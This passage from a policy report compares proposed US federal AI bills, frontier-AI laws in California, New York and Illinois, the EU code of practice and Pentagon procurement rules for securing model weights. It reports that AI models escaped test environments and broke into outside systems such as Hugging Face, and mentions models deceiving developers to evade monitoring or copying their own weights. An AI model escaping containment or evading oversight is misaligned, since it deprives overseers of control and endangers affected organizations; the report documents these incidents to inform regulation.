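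Two stricter proposals followed. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI research.

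| Proposal | Who checks developers | How the government could block a model | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private bodies | Emergency order, with court review later | Overridden in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verification bodies | Commerce Department | Allowed |
| Anthropic's draft | Unlicensed evaluators | Only after convincing a court | Some overridden |
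| MONITOR Act | Private verification bodies | By refusing approval | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Allowed |
| Hazard-level framework | Federal examiners | Not specified | Not addressed |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills that members of Congress were promoting in December, and the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, because it has no binding federal safety standards. They say the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is its timing. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not apply for 18 months, and a developer could release several generations of models before then.

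The last proposal in the table, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), circulated anonymously in Washington in November. It would treat AI much as the United States treats nuclear materials and dangerous germs. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months and specify the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

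Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and check whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. This is the most direct answer to the question of who should inspect model security. Examiners in the building every week would be more likely to notice a forgotten copy of the weights than an auditor who visits twice a year. The examiners also would not depend on the developer for fees, though they might come to sympathize with the people they worked beside.

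The framework's comparison with germs has limits. A biosafety level depends largely on what a germ can do to people, which scientists can study because the germ changes slowly. A model's abilities can change when somebody gives it better tools or instructions, so examiners would have to keep checking its level. The framework is also vaguer about penalties than about inspection. Its section on consequences deals with military and intelligence work, where companies could be held liable for harm if they hid serious risks or ignored warning signs. It doesn't describe what would happen to a developer that didn't answer an examiner's complaint about an ordinary commercial model.

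After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a narrower House bill, a "kill switch" law focused on emergencies. Regulators could slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat, according to Lieu's announcement. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep records for investigators, including the model's weights.

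### An earlier attempt and the bills' prospects

Senators have proposed cybersecurity standards for frontier developers before. In 2024, four senators (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) proposed federal oversight of models more advanced than any that existed then, to stop foreign adversaries and criminals from misusing them. Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described the proposal as a starting point for discussion. A Senate bill later that year, S. 5616, would have set cybersecurity standards for frontier developers, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

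H.R. 9925 could go the same way. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, pushed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. He wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The July text would probably have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face break-in, since it counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident. But it does not specifically require models to be isolated during tests.

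In the Senate, a draft bill would override state laws and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a different bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, outlined a framework based on six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

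Having so many competing plans makes it harder to win a majority for any one of them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, but the committees will have to start over.

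## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states passed laws on frontier models while Congress debated its bills. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. All three laws require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the protection of model weights, but none sets a minimum level of security.

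### Who the laws cover

The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only large ones need a framework.

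The main fines also apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but none of the three laws lets the attorney general fine it for failing to do so.

### What developers must publish about model weights

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. New York and Illinois use the same words. But California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a vague answer should be harder to defend there.

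The word "unreleased" most sensibly covers all weights that the developer hasn't made public, including those behind a commercial product. But the laws also use "release date" for the launch of a model, so a developer could argue that the duty ends when the model goes on sale. The FRONTIER Act avoids this ambiguity by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

None of the laws specifies which attackers the protections should stop or which controls developers must use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to describe their own safeguards and follow them, starting in 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes the Illinois law as stricter, requiring developers to adopt safeguards for their weights from January 2027.

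Outsiders may not learn much from these descriptions. A developer can redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity if it describes the kind of information it removed and keeps the full version for five years. Redaction is reasonable because a complete list of defences would help a thief, but it also makes a weak plan harder to spot.

### How a weak plan can comply

Suppose one developer promises that no more than 20 people will be able to copy its weights, but 25 can. Another promises to limit copying to "staff with a business need" and gives 500 people permission. The first developer has broken its framework and therefore the law. The second probably hasn't, although its weights are much easier to steal. If the law set a maximum of 50 people, only the first developer would meet it.

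A developer can also lower its own standard. If it materially changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either.

A framework that left out weight security would not comply. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Publication lets customers and journalists compare companies, which may embarrass the weakest.

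*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach. AI changes so quickly that early rules might lock in practices that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, so that legislators can write better rules later.

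This argument is good where nobody knows what works, such as how to test whether a model is deceiving its developer. It is weaker for the basic protection of model weights, because the experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the controls for RAND's lower security levels. California also has few ways to verify what companies tell it. SB 53 does not provide for inspectors or require audits, and Ziosi accepts that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

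New York could do somewhat more without a new law. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can write rules to implement it, including extra reporting and publication requirements. The office could ask developers for a much fuller account of how they protect their models' weights, but the act gives it no clear power to decide how secure the weights must be.

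### When developers must report a theft

In all three states, theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or leads to another listed harm, such as a catastrophe that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

If a criminal gang copied a model's weights in March and used them in June for an attack on a hospital in which a patient died, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft in March. The developer would have to report it after the death, but by then it might not know that the attackers had used its model. A report in March could warn hospitals and the police. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours.

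The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might not have qualified either, because loss of control also has to cause death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
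| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue over violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
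| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The fines are small for the biggest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of $50 billion in annual revenue. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the state laws set no daily fines, so a state court might treat a 40-day lapse as a single violation.

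### Whistleblowers and auditors

California has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on employees to reveal when a developer breaks its commitments. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

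If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These rules would have given staff at OpenAI a formal way to bypass managers who ignored them, although a warning about a danger that was not catastrophic might not have been protected. Other employees, such as an engineer who happens to find a forgotten copy of the weights, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

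Illinois has similar protections and also requires audits. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor needs no licence, but it must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The rules on financial conflicts of interest match those for yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act.

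The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted framework, though the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

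Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. This is important because an auditor could find the 25 people in the earlier example. But the auditor checks compliance with a plan the developer wrote, so the company with 500 people could still pass. The developer also only has to give state officials the redacted report, and the section on weight security is likely to have some of the heaviest redactions.

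### How voluntary standards gain legal force

The laws require each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. They don't specify which standards to use. A standard can still become enforceable in four steps:

1. A body such as NIST publishes voluntary guidance on protecting model weights.
2. A large developer promises in its framework to follow the guidance.
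3. The developer stops following it.
4. The attorney general sues, because breaking the framework breaks state law.

NIST cannot fine an AI developer, and Congress would not have to vote on the guidance. But the developer can avoid being held to a demanding standard by leaving it out of its framework.

The laws also let developers follow a federal document instead of state rules, though in California and New York this applies only to incident reports. State officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document violates state law if it then fails to comply. A state could therefore fine a developer for not following federal guidance that was otherwise voluntary.

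Illinois extends this to its whole act, so a suitable federal document could also replace the state's rules on frameworks and audits. The document would have to address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require equally strict outside audits. CAISI's testing agreements would not qualify because they don't require such audits. A separate Illinois bill would have given developers credit for agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements, or for signing certain agreements with a federal agency.

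### How the texts changed

The basic idea of these laws came from the companies. SB 53 requires safety frameworks, which, according to its findings, the major developers had already made an industry best practice. The findings also state that not all of these developers reported enough.

In 2024, California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have created a state division to oversee developers' risk assessments. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The bill never became law. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project then sponsored SB 53.

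Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis, which probably explains why a theft of weights is not reportable by itself. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to the California Legislature. The law firm Steptoe noted that earlier proposals had included outside audits. Developers had reason to welcome all these changes, but that doesn't prove they asked for them.

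New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, but kept the 72-hour deadline.

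Illinois then restored the audits by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Lawyers disagree about the laws' combined effect. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. The texts mostly support the second view, since long passages are identical and a developer that met the strictest version of each duty would satisfy all three laws. OpenAI evidently finds the laws tolerable, because its June blueprint proposes copying them into federal law.

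### Enforcement so far

No enforcement action under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The law came closest to being tested in February, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, which the law makes enforceable, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", Fortune (2026) reported.

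The Hugging Face break-in drew a much stronger response. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company. His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

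Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta is suing under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which apply to businesses in general. Those laws let him ask a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer fails to follow its own framework or fails to report. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.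 Even if 80 such incidents were each a separate violation of SB 53, which is doubtful, the fines could not exceed $80 million.

Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow down AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

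## The European Union's code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already requires developers of the most capable AI models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to do this. Companies helped shape the code but did not have the final say over its text. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break the law.

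### The security duty in the AI Act

The act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that could cause large-scale harm, which the act calls models with systemic risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). This is a tenth of the figure in the US state laws, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European rules but not California's. The European rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

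Article 55 of the act requires these developers to test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The infrastructure includes the data centres that hold the weights. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage, adds that the protection should, if appropriate, cover the model's entire lifecycle, so a developer would need to secure the weights before release.

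The act doesn't define "adequate". European standards bodies may eventually do so in a harmonised standard, which would give any developer that followed it a legal presumption of compliance. Until then, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The code gives them less certainty than a harmonised standard would, because its text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

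### Drafting the code

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work. Thirteen of them developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. The nine who led the safety and security chapter included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

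The experts spent about nine months on the code and published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they collected comments through surveys, working group meetings and separate workshops for model developers. In that draft, from March 2025, they mainly streamlined the structure, clarified the commitments and added details they considered essential.

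The workshops gave developers a channel that most other participants lacked. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, acknowledged the industry's part when the Commission published the code. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said, ASIS International reported. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes (rewards for people who report security flaws), had recommended such programmes to the drafters. It says the final text reflects many of its recommendations, and the code does list bug bounties among its security measures. HackerOne could gain customers from this, but bug bounties are also ordinary good practice.

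There is also evidence that the industry did not get everything it wanted. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A code that repeated what companies wanted would probably have met less opposition. Still, a company can dislike the whole text after winning concessions in parts of it. The security chapter leaves developers considerable freedom, especially in deciding which attackers they need to stop.

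### The security goal

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for each developer to define a security goal that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal has to cover outsiders who don't work for a state, such as criminal gangs, as well as insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do soon.

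This minimum is close to RAND's level 3, which covers criminals and insiders. The code doesn't explicitly require protection against foreign intelligence services. A developer with one of the world's best hacking models could hardly claim that no government would want to steal it, but the developer first decides which attackers to defend against. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore set different security goals, and the regulator would have to persuade the less cautious one to raise its goal.

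The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. This avoids the ambiguity of the US state laws, which refer to "unreleased" weights.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a criminal has little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. But the code doesn't explain how to compare two models. Suppose a closed model is worse than an open one at mathematics and writing but much better at breaking into computers. A developer comparing average scores might decide that the closed model is exempt, even though it would be well worth stealing. As open models improve, more closed models will become exempt.

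### The listed measures

Samwald and colleagues pair each security objective with at least one measure for achieving it. These are some of the main ones:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and places that hold them |
| Prevent copying to unapproved devices | Access controls, with an alert if someone tries |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys on a security chip |
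| Protect weights while the model runs | Confidential computing, as appropriate |
| Prevent unnecessary access | Multifactor login and a review of permissions at least every six months |
| Reduce leaks through software | Limits on how fast data can leave, among other methods |
| Keep out malicious employees | Background checks on people who could reach the weights |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes |
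| Detect intruders | Monitoring tools on every network and device |

The list covers much more than the UK code's single sentence on weights. It also covers the risk that the model itself acts as an insider, by stealing its own weights or sabotaging another model's training.

An inspector could quickly establish whether a company uses 256-bit encryption or when it last reviewed its permissions. Compliance with other parts of the code is more open to argument. The code tells developers to limit the number of people with less restricted access to the weights, but it gives no maximum. It also recommends limiting outgoing data without specifying how much may leave each day.

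A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, if its chips don't support confidential computing, it might run the model on isolated machines that no employee can log in to alone. It would have to explain to the regulator how this prevents people from reading the weights while the model runs. The measures therefore combine prescriptive and outcome-based rules, and the regulator's staff need enough expertise to recognize when a substitute is weaker than the original.

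Developers can introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable. An early experiment therefore does not need the controls meant for a finished frontier model, but a developer that underestimates its model's progress may add protection too late.

### Who checks the model and its security

The code requires independent outsiders to test models with systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. This is stricter than the act, which allows internal or external testing as appropriate, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. The outside testers need expertise in the risk they study and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 working days is enough for most kinds of test.

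One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip outside testing of a particular risk if the new model is at least similarly safe to an earlier one that already counts as safe. The new model generally has to score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk. A developer could hardly use this exception for cyber risk if its model set new records for hacking.

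The other exception applies if the developer can't find qualified testers. It has to start looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 working days. If it finds none, it may release the model anyway, after accounting for the extra uncertainty of having no outside test. This prevents a few testing firms from blocking every release. But a developer could reject a demanding tester as unqualified, so the regulator needs to look closely at failed searches.

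After release, developers have to give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the most capable versions of their models. Developers may not punish researchers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 working days. These provisions make it harder for a company to keep an embarrassing result secret.

The rules are looser for checks on a developer's own security. Samwald and colleagues call for independent security reviews if a developer's "internal expertise is inadequate". A developer with a large security team could argue that it needs no outside review, even though the team would be judging its own work. The code also asks for frequent simulated attacks, as appropriate to the risk, but employees can carry them out.

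The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees much more than the public does. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must give the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The report covers the security goal, the measures in place and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it. Under the Illinois law, by comparison, state officials get only a redacted audit report. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 working days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report first.

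The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises not to proceed if its model fails them. If the AI Office thinks the criteria are too lenient, it will usually have to object after customers have started using the model.

The code counts theft of a frontier model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody is hurt. The deadline is two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike the three US states, the European regulator could therefore hear of a theft before it led to an injury, provided that the developer noticed it.

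### What signing gains and who signed

Developers must comply with the act whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, those that sign can show compliance by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Those that don't sign have to show compliance another way. In 2025 Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

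By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code:

- The American signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- France's Mistral AI, Germany's Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere also signed.
- Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.
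- Meta was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

Most of the American companies that signed Trump's accord in September 2026 had already accepted more detailed commitments in Europe. The part of the code that xAI accepted includes the protections for model weights. Meta's refusal matters less because the code isn't the only source of its duties. The AI Office can ask Meta how it secures a model with systemic risk, but it can't hold the company to the measures listed in the code.

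CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations around the world. That is plausible for developers that sell the same model everywhere. They would gain little by protecting the weights less well in California than in Ireland, because a thief needs to steal only one copy.

### Powers and fines

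The security duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce it only a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a developer's practices and ask for improvements. The European Commission has said that these talks will continue and may intensify after August 2026. If the talks fail, the AI Office can demand information, test the model, require the developer to reduce a risk, or impose a fine. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled, and the threat of a recall gives developers a reason to prevent theft.

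The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the calculation is

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion.

For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent would be only €6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million, or 7.5 percent of turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Even €15 million is many times California's limit for a single violation. The Commission could also fine a developer for inadequate security even if the developer had followed its own framework.

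The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, added detailed procedures. Officials evaluating a model can ask for access to its source code, its weights and the computers that host it. They can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether those experts have had recent contracts with AI developers. In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on preliminary evidence of a violation. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

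Access to the hosting computers could let European officials check a developer's security directly, which CAISI's voluntary agreements don't guarantee. But the Commission can also ask a developer to switch off logs of the officials' activity, so that the company can't learn the test questions. Security teams use the same kind of logs to detect theft of the weights, so officials would need a separate way to record who accessed them.

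The EU amended the AI Act shortly before enforcement began, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not change the date for the rules on general-purpose models.

Enforcement also depends on enough skilled staff. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission was setting up a team of 38 officials. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organization Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which may be the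 easiest way to learn that a company's security report is false.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

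Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission was asking developers how they prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor the use of their models after release. Some leading developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

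Developers have to answer these requests. If a developer doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the developer for failing to reply. Even before the AI Office has proved that a developer's security is poor, it can therefore act against that developer for withholding information.

In September the Commission became more openly critical. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

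OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their models entered other organizations' systems during tests. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarized a Euronews report. By mid-October there was no public finding that either company had broken the law.

The two cases raise the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes before its developer puts it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The act exempts research, testing and development, and he thinks its drafters never imagined models escaping from tests.

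The Commission takes a broader view. An unnamed official accepted that it wouldn't police testing as such, but argued that the act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. On this reading, the act would cover the July break-in because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the exemption better, and a court might hesitate to say that a developer put a model into service by losing control of it. But Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it requires developers to reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Companies that signed the code have also promised to protect their models throughout development, although a voluntary promise can't widen the law's scope.

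If the act didn't apply until a model went on sale, the Commission might be unable to fine a developer whose poor security let a thief copy the model before its release.

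## Security rules for AI bought by the US military

The US Defense Department can impose security rules on AI developers by refusing to buy from those that don't accept them. Congress ordered it to write such rules in its annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which became law for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the department to create a security framework for the AI it buys and to make its contractors follow it. Ferraro calls this "an important first" in *CMMC for AI*, an article for the law firm Crowell & Moring.

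### What section 1513 requires

The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), doesn't list specific controls. It tells the secretary of defense which risks and practices the framework has to cover, including:

- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data
- tampering by attackers
- weak points in the supply chain, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data
- the Pentagon's own workforce, including disloyal insiders and people who need training
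- routine security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reports

The framework covers model weights, source code, training data, the software for testing a system and the methods used to develop it.

Protection should match the harm to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or tampered with the system. The Pentagon must prioritize the most capable systems, which attackers are likely to want most. At the highest level of protection, contractors must provide security similar to that of national security systems, the computer systems the government uses for purposes such as intelligence and military command.

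That goal is much more specific than anything in the state laws. It may also be as hard to reach as RAND's level 5, because a company offering a popular chatbot can't disconnect its servers from the internet. The word "similar" lets the Pentagon accept somewhat weaker security.

The secretary decides what goes into the framework but must seek to collaborate with industry and academia through some form of public-private partnership. Companies are therefore consulted but have no vote, unlike utilities, which vote on rules for the power grid. As far as feasible, the framework must also draw on existing documents, such as NIST's Special Publication 800 series of computer security guides, and extend schemes the Pentagon already runs.

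To make the rules binding, the Pentagon has to amend its purchasing regulations or "take other similar action". The rules would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon under a contract or other agreement, so they would cover a cloud provider as well as the developer whose model it hosts.

Congress also told the Pentagon to keep the rules narrow where feasible and fit them to each company's task. The secretary has to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

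If a developer sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public, and the rules protect only the copy on military servers, a thief could steal identical weights from the commercial service. The act's definitions support a wider reading, because they include all the components involved in developing and deploying a system that the Pentagon acquires. But a developer's next model would probably fall outside the rules until the Pentagon bought it, even if it was more dangerous than the current one.

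### What the Pentagon has produced

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework. Section 1513 set no deadline for finishing it, only for a status update to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026. The update didn't have to be public, so the work may be further along than outsiders can tell.

Several related parts of the same act do have deadlines:

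| Due date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2026 | Update to Congress on section 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on threats to the Pentagon's AI and its security measures, under section 1512 |
| 1 June 2027 | A standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, under section 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of the major AI systems in use, under section 1533 |

The August report is part of a wider review of the Pentagon's own AI security policy, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. The act also requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The guidance could help the Pentagon fill in the top tier of its framework.

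Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress set no performance thresholds for the assessments under section 1533. The compulsory assessments also exclude systems with fewer than 500 users a year. A hacking model used by only 50 military specialists could therefore go unassessed, although it might be among the Pentagon's most dangerous models.

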